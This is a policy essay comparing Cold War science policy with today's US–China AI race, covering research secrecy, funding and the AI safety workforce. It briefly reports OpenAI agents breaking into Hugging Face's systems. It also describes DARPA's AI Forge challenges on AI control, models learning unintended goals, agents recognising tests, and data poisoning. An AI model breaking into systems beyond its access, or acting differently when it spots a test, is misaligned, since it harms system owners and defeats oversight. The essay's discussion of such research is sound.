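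The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, first sought a law to control cryptographic research. When that failed, he arranged for researchers to voluntarily send the agency their papers when they submitted them to journals. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the researchers. Davida objected that voluntary review could be a step towards compulsory review. Instead, the arrangement collapsed after about a decade because so many people were using cryptography.

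The NSA had more success working through research funding. From 1977 the NSF sent it research proposals on cryptography for comment. The NSA let through one by Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the grant to help develop RSA, an encryption system that became central to internet security. According to the NSA's history, the proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat. In 1980 the NSA told the NSF that publishing the results of new projects by Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman would harm national security, and offered to fund the work itself. Adleman feared that his results would be classified, so he held out for an NSF grant. He got one on condition that he submit any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT refused that wording for Rivest, whose grant came nine months after Adleman's.

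The NSA also influenced the national encryption standard of the 1970s. IBM had planned a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the compromise left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to try than IBM's design. Hellman and Diffie campaigned publicly for a stronger standard and lost. They had been free to choose their topic, publish and criticise the NSA, but the agency still determined much of the encryption that banks and companies used.

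Inman later said the harm to intelligence had been smaller than he feared, because few people outside governments adopted strong encryption quickly. With hindsight, he would have asked how soon encryption could protect American companies. This does not make his worry in 1977 unreasonable, since nobody then knew how fast the methods would spread.

### The rule of 1985 and the ways round it

Concern about cryptography was part of a larger worry that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from open American science. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) weighed the short-term risks of openness against its long-term benefit to American military technology. The panel behind it, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, concluded that open scientific communication was a minor source of the leakage. In an appendix, Wallerstein left open whether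 the cryptographers' arrangement could work in other fields. But he noted that cryptography was unusual because it had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and because the NSA had the technical skill to judge their work.

In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should classify information where national security requires control. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. This policy gives universities a clear rule to cite, because an official who wants secrecy has to justify classifying the work. But other laws still apply, including those on exports.

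*Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan, 2026) explains a weakness in how the rule works with the export regulations. Under those regulations, research counts as fundamental only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or security reasons. Suppose the Army pays a professor to study a new semiconductor and sets no limits on publication. A doctoral student from China can work on the project. If the next grant, on the same topic, requires the Army's approval before publication and the professor signs, the research is no longer fundamental. Explaining some of it to the same student may then require an export licence, even though none of it is classified.

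| Measure | What it controls | Can the work still count as fundamental? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Who may see the results | No |
| Sponsor's approval before publication | Whether and when results appear | No |
| "Controlled unclassified information" | Who may handle sensitive but unclassified material | No |
| Review of foreign ties | Who receives a grant | Yes |
| Rejection of a proposal | Which projects get money | Yes |

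NSDD-189's protection is narrow, as the last two rows show. It covers the results of research that already has funding, but gives scientists no right to a grant, a job or their choice of topic.

Agencies also have trouble using classification as the directive prescribes. Nobody at the NSF or the NIH can classify new information as secret, and Donovan was told that the two agencies almost never refer such information to an agency that can. University officials have reported that the Energy Department and others are instead treating nearly all basic research as potentially sensitive. If that is accurate, the government is restricting research without having to justify secrecy.

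### From guarding results to vetting people

In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of technology. Prosecutors found spying hard to prove, so many of their cases against academics concerned undeclared jobs or grants in China. The department ended the initiative in 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said that grouping the cases under one initiative had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department judged people with family or ethnic ties to China by a different standard.

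NIH ran its own investigations into scientists' undisclosed affiliations, patents or funding. By Donovan's count, 119 scientists, almost half of those investigated, lost their jobs. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, now requires applicants for federal research money to declare their foreign ties. Agencies are expected to turn down applicants with recent links to institutions that hostile governments or their militaries support.

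There is a good case for compulsory disclosure. An agency cannot judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about, and some foreign contracts have encouraged researchers to lie on their American applications. Disclosure also leaves scientists free to publish. It is fairer than the 1958 affidavit in one respect, because officials can check whether someone has a contract with a Chinese university but not what a student believes. Donovan notes that there are few public examples of harm from sharing basic research, but this is weak evidence of safety because the government might keep the worst examples secret.

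Donovan argues that penalties for undeclared ties, combined with unclear rules about what needs protecting, have created a culture of fear in universities. He thinks this makes universities more likely to exclude people of certain ethnic backgrounds from work that has little to do with national security. He also reports that agencies denied funding to some researchers who had no credible link to a foreign talent programme, while scientists in several recent misconduct cases returned to their laboratories. His account of a culture of fear is a judgement, not a measurement of how scientists have reacted. Still, a professor who avoids federal money out of fear has lost some freedom to choose research topics, even if no official has objected to any of them.

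Vetting can also defeat its own purpose, because a rejected applicant still has the idea and may take it abroad. Donovan's main example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s on suspicion of Communist sympathies. He went on to build China's missile and space programmes. His case shows that exclusion can backfire badly, though not how often it does.

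Donovan used to run research security at the White House science office, so he knows the system well, though he relies in places on what colleagues and university officials have told him. He wants the government to classify what is truly dangerous and leave the rest open. The SAFE Research Act, still a proposal in Congress when he wrote in March 2026, would move in the other direction by barring federal funding for research with people from adversary countries. He argues that China could then push Americans out of a large international project by having one of its scientists join.

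The security measures are also expensive. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, estimated that secure buildings and compliance staff could add $1 million to $3 million a year to a research programme that costs $1 million to $3 million. A wealthy university may manage to pay this, much as Harvard could do without the NDEA's loans. Smaller universities and start-ups often can't afford the vetting, and would have to leave the restricted research to others.

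## How closely does today's AI race policy resemble the post-Sputnik programmes?

American officials now justify much of their science policy by the need to stay ahead of China in AI, and vetting researchers' foreign ties is a small part of that policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is headed "Winning the Race", and in its opening statement President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. Trump raised the alarm himself, whereas in 1957 newspapers, scientists and politicians pressed a president who thought the alarm overdone.

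### What the administration has set out to do

*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Some of the plan concerns caution, and *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the policy database AGORA, lists evaluations and interpretability (research on how a model reaches its answers) among the plan's priorities.

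In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which is meant to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Energy Department is connecting supercomputers, government data, AI models and laboratory instruments for researchers to use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called it the "largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since the Apollo program", according to *White House Orders AI for Science*.

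The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid and quantum computing. Three are about weapons or nuclear security: designing weapon components faster, qualifying materials for the nuclear arsenal, and tracing nuclear debris to its source. In 1958 Congress separated civilian and military space work by making NASA a civilian agency and leaving weapons in space to the Pentagon. Genesis combines civilian and weapons research in one programme with shared computing, which could make it harder to keep the civilian research open.

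The day before that announcement, Kratsios's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026) proposed a new model for federal research funding to replace the one Vannevar Bush outlined in 1945. Kratsios argues that the government depends too much on "a narrow set of legacy institutions", mainly universities, and should put individual scientists first. He wants more fellowships that students can take to any university, more long grants and faster decisions. He also favours "golden tickets", which let one reviewer rescue an unusual proposal that a panel would reject. A critic in Tech Policy Press notes that Bush printed his advisory committees' contributions, so readers could trace his ideas to them, whereas Kratsios published under his own name alone.

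*Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), a budget memo for fiscal year 2028, turns these ideas into guidance for agencies. Kratsios and budget director Russell Vought tell agencies to treat Genesis as a central priority, favour the physical sciences and engineering, and pay students and researchers directly where they can.

The fellowships in this plan differ from those of the NDEA, the 1958 education law. Congress tied NDEA fellowships to new or growing doctoral programmes because it wanted to build up universities, while Kratsios wants universities to compete for students who already have funding. Kratsios and Vought's suggestion that fellows might owe some form of service does resemble the NDEA, which forgave part of the loans of students who became teachers. They define service broadly enough to include academic research or starting a company.

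Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects in the first Genesis awards, according to GovConWire, while national laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. This doesn't support the claim of Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, who told Physics World that the administration wants to "destroy universities". But most of the awards are small. The American Institute of Physics' *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that the largest, for $60 million over three years, is about a fifth of the total, which leaves roughly $240 million for the other 277 projects, or less than $0.9 million each on average. Universities depend far more on the NSF, so its budget is a better test of Parthasarathy's claim.

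### Where the $5 billion comes from

The White House promised "more than $5 billion" in federal commitments. AIP and GovConWire give figures for some of the contributors.

| Contributor | Announced commitment |
|---|---|
| Pentagon | over $200 million for 2026, over $1.3 billion for 2027 |
| NSF | $380 million for automated laboratories, over $80 million for data infrastructure, up to $100 million for datasets |
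| Energy Department | over $250 million for research awards |
| NASA | over $100 million over the next few years |
| Companies and other partners | over $800 million |

The federal items total about $2.4 billion, less than half of the headline figure, and more than 60% of this federal money comes from the Pentagon. The partners' $800 million may include in-kind contributions, such as the $40 million in cloud credits and AI use that Google has promised. The largest item, the Pentagon's money for 2027, depends on a budget that Congress has not yet passed.

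Much of the federal money is also not new. Kratsios told a House committee that it would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Congress added far more money after Sputnik, relative to the economy. The NDEA's $1 billion was about 0.2% of a year's GDP in 1958, while $5 billion is less than 0.02% of today's. Students had to repay much of the NDEA money, but even allowing for that, the share was several times larger. Federal spending on civilian R&D then grew about fivefold between 1960 and 1966. Genesis is therefore far smaller than Apollo in funding. Kratsios may have been thinking of people and equipment, since the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff.

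### Is American science growing or shrinking?

The growth after Sputnik extended to fields far from rocketry, such as medicine. Today's AI programmes come as the administration is trying to cut most other civilian science. Kratsios told the committee that overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027.

Congress makes the final decision and has so far refused the deepest cuts. For fiscal year 2026 the administration requested $3.9 billion for the NSF, 57% less than the previous year's $9.06 billion. Congress enacted $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3%. For 2027 the administration again asked to cut the NSF by more than half, along with cuts of 23% to NASA and 15% to the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's 'golden age of science' report*. That would leave the NSF with less than $4.4 billion. At the start of December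 2026, Congress had not enacted a full-year budget for 2027. The senators who draft the spending bills had proposed a modest increase for the NSF, but their counterparts in the House had not.

An enacted budget doesn't guarantee that researchers get the money. At the hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and about large gaps between planned and actual spending in 2026. He said he was not aware of the details. Democrats also asked whether his office was interfering in individual NSF grants, and he denied it (McKenzie, 2026, *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*).

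Sources disagree about the national total. Physics World reports that the 2027 request would cut government R&D by 22%. But Donovan (2026) writes in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* that the administration has proposed the largest R&D budget in history, with most of it going to the Pentagon's development and testing. These claims can't both describe the same total. They may refer to different years, or the 22% may leave out much of the Pentagon's spending. Even a large rise in weapons development would do little for a university chemist.

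Other fields stand to lose more from the requested cut of over $4 billion a year to the NSF's budget than from AI. If the NSF spread its $560 million for Genesis over four years, it would spend $140 million a year, or 1.6% of its 2026 budget. If Congress accepted the cut, other fields would suffer almost as much even without Genesis.

The contrast with the years after 1957 is mainly in what the two administrations asked for. Congress went along with Eisenhower's expansion and has resisted most of the NSF cuts Trump requested. Even so, young scientists may be reacting to the uncertainty. According to an American Institute of Physics report summarised by Physics World, 29% of foreign citizens who earned American doctorates in physics or astronomy left the country in 2025, up from 16% in 2024. About 12% of American citizens with new physics doctorates left, up from 5% two years earlier. During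 the jobs crisis of 1970, 14% of all new physics PhDs went abroad. Visa restrictions may explain some of the recent departures of foreign citizens, but not those of Americans.

### Who pays, and where the experts work

In 1964 the federal government paid for two-thirds of American R&D. Companies now spend about $700 billion a year on it. Kratsios says this is more than three times what government and higher education spend combined. According to Donovan, companies fund a third of basic research, up from 19% in 2000.

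The imbalance is greater in AI. Kratsios writes that American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025, more than the combined cost of the Apollo and Manhattan projects, adjusted for inflation. The comparison is loose, because much of that money buys buildings, chips and power for commercial services. But the $5 billion for Genesis is little more than 1% of the companies' total.

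Companies also did much of the work in the 1950s, but the government paid for it, and many engineers lost work when it cut spending. The jobs of most leading AI researchers now depend on investors and customers. Kratsios writes that the teams able to run the largest computing clusters "mostly work at a handful of companies", on salaries no university can match. A nuclear physicist in 1955 could stay at a university because the Atomic Energy Commission would buy it an accelerator, but no agency now buys universities the multibillion-dollar clusters that companies use to train the most capable models.

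The administration does not intend to close that gap. Kratsios and Vought advise against "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant" and tell agencies to prefer work that industry is unlikely to do on its own. Some AI safety research would fit that description, but they do not list it among their priorities. Genesis mostly pays scientists to use AI in biology, physics or engineering, whereas ARPA built up AI as a field in the 1960s, when hardly anyone else would pay for it.

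Companies and the military are also becoming closer. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes the rise of "patriotic tech", in which commercial AI firms seek defence contracts and present their work as support for the American government. Her examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet. Physicists became tied to the Pentagon because it was almost their only source of money. The AI companies have other customers, so they can refuse military work more easily. But Bego, citing a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, warns that the relationship is risky for them too.

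### Government secrets and company secrets

Government secrecy, which kept Eisenhower from calming the public after Sputnik, still matters in AI, particularly in the weapons projects of the Genesis Mission. But frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, can keep their methods secret without government approval. The 1985 directive on open research does not help outsiders see those methods, because it restrains only the government.

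US policymakers propose to loosen some restrictions on government-funded research and tighten others. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) promises to "roll back over-classification" that keeps people from contributing. It also plans automated vetting of proposals, continuous monitoring of some funded projects and more counter-intelligence support for research centres. AIP reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of the Energy Department's laboratories. If the Senate agrees, some foreign scientists could lose access to laboratories at the centre of Genesis, even when the research is unclassified.

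### How do officials measure China?

Today's comparisons of national research spending resemble the misread count of Soviet graduates. Kratsios writes that China's R&D has reached "full parity" with America's by some metrics, after adjusting for purchasing power. The adjustment accounts for lower prices in China.

R&D spending does not measure progress in AI, and comparisons of Chinese and American spending depend heavily on the exchange rate. China spent about 3.6 trillion yuan on R&D in 2024. At the market rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that is about $500 billion, or half the American total. At a purchasing-power rate of about 3.5, it is just over $1 trillion, roughly equal to the American total. The second figure is better for comparing how many researchers each country can hire, since Chinese salaries are lower, but it overstates what China can buy on world markets, such as imported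 instruments.

Kratsios at least names the adjustment and says that parity depends on the metric, while officials in the 1950s repeated the Soviet figure without its author's warnings. He is also right that today's rival is economically stronger than the Soviet Union, whose economy was much smaller than America's.

AI models are easier to compare than missiles were. Chinese companies such as Moonshot release models that anyone can download and test, so exaggerated claims about China's public models are unlikely to last long. Outsiders still cannot examine the models that companies keep private, and tests do not reveal what the Chinese government intends to do with AI.

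### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can do harm even if no race exists. It can lead each side to assume the worst of the other, make cooperation look naive, and leave developers feeling they have no time for safety. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh renewed the argument, this time against the claim that the United States and China are racing to build machines that match or exceed human intelligence.

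A simple game shows how a mistaken belief could start a race. In it, each country can develop AI carefully or fast. The table gives invented scores for how good each result is for your country.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| You are careful | 4 | 0 |
| You go fast | 3 | 2 |

The best result is for both sides to be careful, and the worst is to be careful alone. If you think the chance that your rival will be careful is *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* on average, and going fast is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If a false report lowers your estimate from 80% to 50%, going fast becomes the better choice. Your rival sees you go fast and does the same, which makes the report true.

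Suppose instead that going fast against a careful rival is worth 5 rather than 3, because the winner gains a lasting advantage. Going fast is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever you believe about the rival. Both countries race even if they understand each other perfectly, so changing the rhetoric would not stop them. To stop, they would need an agreement that each could verify. Much of the dispute over race framing depends on which of these situations is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured the payoffs well.

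The missile gap is the standard example of a race based on a mistake. After Sputnik, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, a new intelligence estimate, based partly on satellite photographs, put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force through the 1960s.

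This only partly supports the critics. Most of the American build-up came after officials knew the gap did not exist, so the mistaken belief cannot explain all of it. Military planning and domestic politics kept the build-up going. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to build missiles, especially after it backed down over Cuba in 1962. The episode shows how hard it is to stop a programme once its original justification has gone. It is weaker evidence that the two countries would have avoided an arms race if the first estimates had been right.

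Bego describes how race framing could spread to other countries. As American AI companies move closer to their government, other countries worry more about depending on them and build their own "sovereign" AI systems. That adds competitors and makes cooperation harder. She projects this from recent trends and admits that it is speculative.

Those who accept the framing reply that the rivalry exists whatever it is called. Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project writes in the project's *A New Endless Frontier* (2026) that the old model of American science has gone, partly because "we have a peer competitor". The White House adds in its security strategy that leading in AI makes the country less likely to be surprised by a foreign breakthrough. This is a reasonable argument for doing research, including research on what a rival could do, but it does not by itself justify releasing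 or deploying systems before they have been properly tested.

The administration's own documents allow for some restraint. In the strategy, officials accept that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve American interests in some areas, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in space, but they do not propose a similar limit on AI. Kratsios also writes that competition does not determine how countries adopt AI, or even necessarily when.

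Race framing won money for research in 1958, when Congress passed the NDEA, but since 2025 it has not led the White House to support science funding in general. The administration wants to win the AI race, yet it has twice asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half. Worry about China may be one reason Congress refused the first time.

### China's plans and the talks of 2026

In a plan published in 2017, China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 concentrates on getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. Bego distinguishes the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks China is better placed in the last two. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts about a race to superhuman AI. Published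 plans are imperfect evidence, though, since they would leave out any secret programme.

Chinese officials have also begun to speak more openly about the dangers of AI. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance that discussed threats to human survival. The essay is not binding, but it gives Americans who assume that China will never slow down for safety some reason to doubt that assumption.

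The United States and China are also discussing AI with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included it.

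The talks are evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that governments which see themselves in a race will refuse to cooperate. So is the Cold War, since talks on a nuclear test ban began only a year after Sputnik. Those negotiators could hope to measure nuclear explosions. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be much harder to check, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly the same from the outside as one that doesn't.

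## Who pays and employs AI safety researchers today?

Verifying a promise about military AI would take people who know how to test AI systems, and few people do that for a living. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed public count, estimates that about 600 people worldwide do technical AI safety research and another 500 or so work on related policy, governance and advocacy. By comparison, American physics had just over 20,000 people in 1967.

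### Counting heads

The author listed 70 technical organisations, three of which had closed, and looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications. The final figure for each was "an intuitive guess" in full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one. Sorting the active organisations by type of employer gives this split.

| Employer | Technical staff | Share |
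|---|---|---|
| Non-profits, start-ups, training programmes and independents | 332 | 55% |
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Frontier labs (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | 90 | 15% |
| Governments (almost all at the UK AI Security Institute) | 51 | 8% |

The figure for the labs is probably too low. One reader commented that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The author had counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and accepted that this misses lab staff who spend only part of their time on this work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds 300 to 400 people, about four times the 90 in the table. The difference probably comes from definitions, since people who block abusive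 users or write safety policies can count as safety staff without doing research. Hiring in the six months between the two estimates can hardly explain it.

Another reader also suspected that the total was too low. In 2022 the same author had estimated that there were under 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 had raised that estimate to over 100. If each new count finds people the earlier ones missed, the latest is presumably missing some too. The reader suggested an undercount of 50 to 100%, which would put the true figure for 2025 between about 900 and 1,200.

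The author replied that part of the revision came from a change of method. The newer model treats each organisation as if it had always had its present staff, so it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. This inflates the totals for early years and makes the author's estimate of the field's growth, 21% a year, too low. Growth from 300 researchers in the 2022 count to 600 in the 2025 count works out to 26% a year, but some of that increase comes from organisations the author missed the first time.

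Counting publications avoids guessing at staff numbers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles of the labs' research outputs and had an AI model judge how likely each was to be about safety. Google DeepMind's titles came from an index of papers, while those of OpenAI and Anthropic came from the companies' websites, where each company chooses what to display. The share of publications about safety is also a poor guide to how many people did the work.

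The largest gap in the 2025 headcount is China, for which it includes only one technical group, with ten people at Peking University. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that follows the field, identified 28 key research groups in July 2026, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). If the other 27 were as large as the Peking University group, they would add 270 people and raise the world total by nearly half.

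Concordia AI also counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, but these are single months, and output can jump before a conference deadline. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk, argued that independent researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign foundations can't easily help, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. Chinese safety researchers therefore depend mostly on universities and other established institutions, and China has hardly any of the non-profits that employ so many safety researchers elsewhere.

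### Where the ratio of 400 to 1 comes from

The non-profits rely mainly on philanthropy. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) reports that for every $400 spent each year on advancing AI capabilities, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security.

In a note explaining the ratio, the Forum compares worldwide capabilities investment "of the order of hundreds of billions of dollars" a year with about $200 million a year for safety. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the first figure and a 2025 handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff for the second. These figures imply a ratio higher than 400 to 1, which would put capabilities investment at only $80 billion. The ratio would be 1,000 to 1 with $200 billion of investment, and 2,000 to 1 with Kratsios's figure of $400 billion for American AI infrastructure in 2025.

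Other problems make the ratio too high. The $200 million leaves out safety spending by governments and the labs themselves. It may also be out of date, because the Forum cites the same chapter for grants made up to 2023, and philanthropists have given more since. Longview Philanthropy alone directed over $50 million to reducing AI risks in 2025. The ratio also doesn't compare spending on researchers alone, since most of the investment in capabilities buys chips, buildings and power, while safety grants mostly pay salaries. The Forum is surely right that the gap is enormous, but the ratio of 400 doesn't measure it accurately.

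The $200 million figure fits the headcount reasonably well. In the 2025 count, about 850 technical and non-technical people worked outside the frontier labs and governments. Divided among them, the money comes to around $235,000 each, a plausible yearly cost for a researcher with overheads and some computing. Universities and start-ups have other income, so the true philanthropic total could be lower.

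### A few donors, and the AI fortunes

Most of this money comes from a small number of American and British funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had made about $330 million in grants by 2023, and its 2025 call for technical proposals was due to award roughly $40 million. Paris Peace Forum attributes much of the field's growth after 2016 to one foundation, whose preferences influenced fellowships, university grants and new organisations at the same time. American oceanography depended on the Navy in a similar way, although the Navy had military aims that a foundation does not.

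AI safety grantees have already lost one donor suddenly. A fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. The fund collapsed with the exchange in 2022, and no other donor was ready to take over all its grantees.

Future donations may depend on the AI companies themselves. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, forecasts that people who grew rich from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Most of that would presumably go to other causes, but 1% would be $400 million, twice the Forum's figure for all philanthropic safety research.

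Coefficient Giving already supports people who check the labs' work. It gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The 2025 count listed ten technical staff at Redwood, so a grant of that size suggests fast growth, a long grant period or heavy spending on computing.

Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the frontier labs are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less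 valuable if AI development slowed. That could be true of funding for work on future systems, but people would still be using the existing ones.

AI safety is short of people as well as money. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* appeals for people to found new safety organisations and describes critical problems "that no one owns". The foundation would have less reason to advertise for founders if it had plenty of good applicants for every problem.

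### Governments as employers and funders

Most governments hire their own people to test AI models but don't pay outsiders to do research. The table is based on the Paris Peace Forum's July 2026 survey, which focuses on AI and cybersecurity.

| Country | Main testing body | Money for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Several grant schemes, some open to researchers abroad |
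| United States | CAISI | None from CAISI itself |
| Canada | AI safety institute | A research programme of about C$27 million, and separate grants co-funded by the signals-intelligence agency |
| Germany | Institute approved in June 2026 | None so far |
| France | INESIA | Arrangements not yet specified |
| Japan | AI safety institute | None |

The British institute is the largest government employer in the 2025 headcount, with 50 technical staff and 25 in governance. The Forum describes the institute's grants as one of the most developed public portfolios in AI safety. The biggest scheme, the Alignment Project, pooled money from several sources and has closed its first round. The Forum calls it the first international fund of its kind.

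CAISI, the American counterpart, had ten people by the same count, all listed under governance. It has assessed dozens of frontier models, some in classified settings. CAISI works through a taskforce that draws on other agencies, so its headcount understates the American effort. But it is harder for outsiders to count staff on loan from an intelligence agency or to read their results.

Intelligence agencies can fund open research. Canada's signals-intelligence agency and its research council, for example, jointly fund unclassified, publishable research on robust and safe AI, in projects worth several million dollars each. The Forum finds that in the United States, open university research where AI and cybersecurity overlap depends mainly on the NSF, whose budget is under pressure. The Forum does not mention the closest American equivalent to the British grants, a programme the US government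 had announced a month earlier.

### AI Forge

On 1 June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge* announced a programme that DARPA and the NSF had designed in close collaboration with CAISI. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for it the year before. The accompanying guide for universities, also titled *AI Forge*, sets out 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability, AI control (which DARPA defines as building systems that reliably carry out human intent) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA says it is funding this work because these problems lack an immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them.

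Academics had little visible part in choosing the problems. At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials agreed on the challenges. DARPA also drew on the Action Plan and on conversations with its authors. Neither DARPA nor the NSF names a university or a professor among the participants. The NSF may have represented academic science, and officials may have consulted researchers informally. But DARPA did not ask universities what they could contribute until June, after the list was complete.

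DARPA plans to revise the list every six months. Universities belong to the forum that will fund and guide the projects, so they could have a say in later versions. Frequent revision has a drawback for doctoral students, because the official list could change ten times during the five years or so that they need to finish.

Many of the challenges would interest any safety researcher. They include AI systems that learn a different goal from the intended one, and tests that fail because an AI agent recognises them as tests. The sponsor wants to use AI in war, so it needs to know when AI will fail, much as the sponsors of Vela Uniform needed to tell a bomb from an earthquake. But DARPA has already answered some questions that a researcher might want to ask. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning after deployment, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false data. DARPA "takes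 the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks only how to make such systems secure. A team that suspected the risks were greater would have trouble fitting its project to the challenge.

Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the competition. AI Forge's website describes these steps:

1. A university joins the forum and submits one five-page abstract on one challenge.
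2. A Governing Council chooses which teams will present at a "Pitch Day".
3. The council picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates a contract with each university.
4. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

Of the 13 government sponsors on the website, 11 are military or intelligence bodies. The other two are the NSF and CAISI. The terms are still fairly open, since the research has to qualify as fundamental and teams should release their work under a permissive open-source licence. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, but other foreign researchers can join if they are approved before the pitch.

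The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for ten people for a year. One project for each of the 15 challenges would support 150 people for a year, more than all the university researchers in the 2025 count. DARPA would have to make 27 maximum-size awards to match Coefficient Giving's 2025 call. The programme's website shows 129 participating institutions, but no active projects or published outcomes so far.

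The promised computing power and access to frontier models may matter as much to universities as the money. Industry produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and academia produced one, according to the Paris Peace Forum. AI Forge teams do not pay for computing out of their $1.5 million, and there is no fixed limit on how much they can request. In the first round, they get it through the cloud, partly as credits for using models. Such credits normally let researchers query a model but not see its inner workings, which is enough for some of the challenges but not for much of interpretability research.

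### Inside the labs or outside?

Most researchers who want to study the newest models still have to join a lab or ask one for access. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) explain why they stayed at Stanford and the University of Texas when friends and colleagues left academia. They argue that as labs draw professors and students away from universities, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They call the result a "Silicon Tower", in which a small group can work with models months ahead of anything the public has seen.

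In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Chandar and Frazier worry about what universities lose, while Bengio's advice also implies that safety-minded people do too little good at these companies. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that employs safety researchers, so he can offer them an alternative and has some interest in recruiting them.

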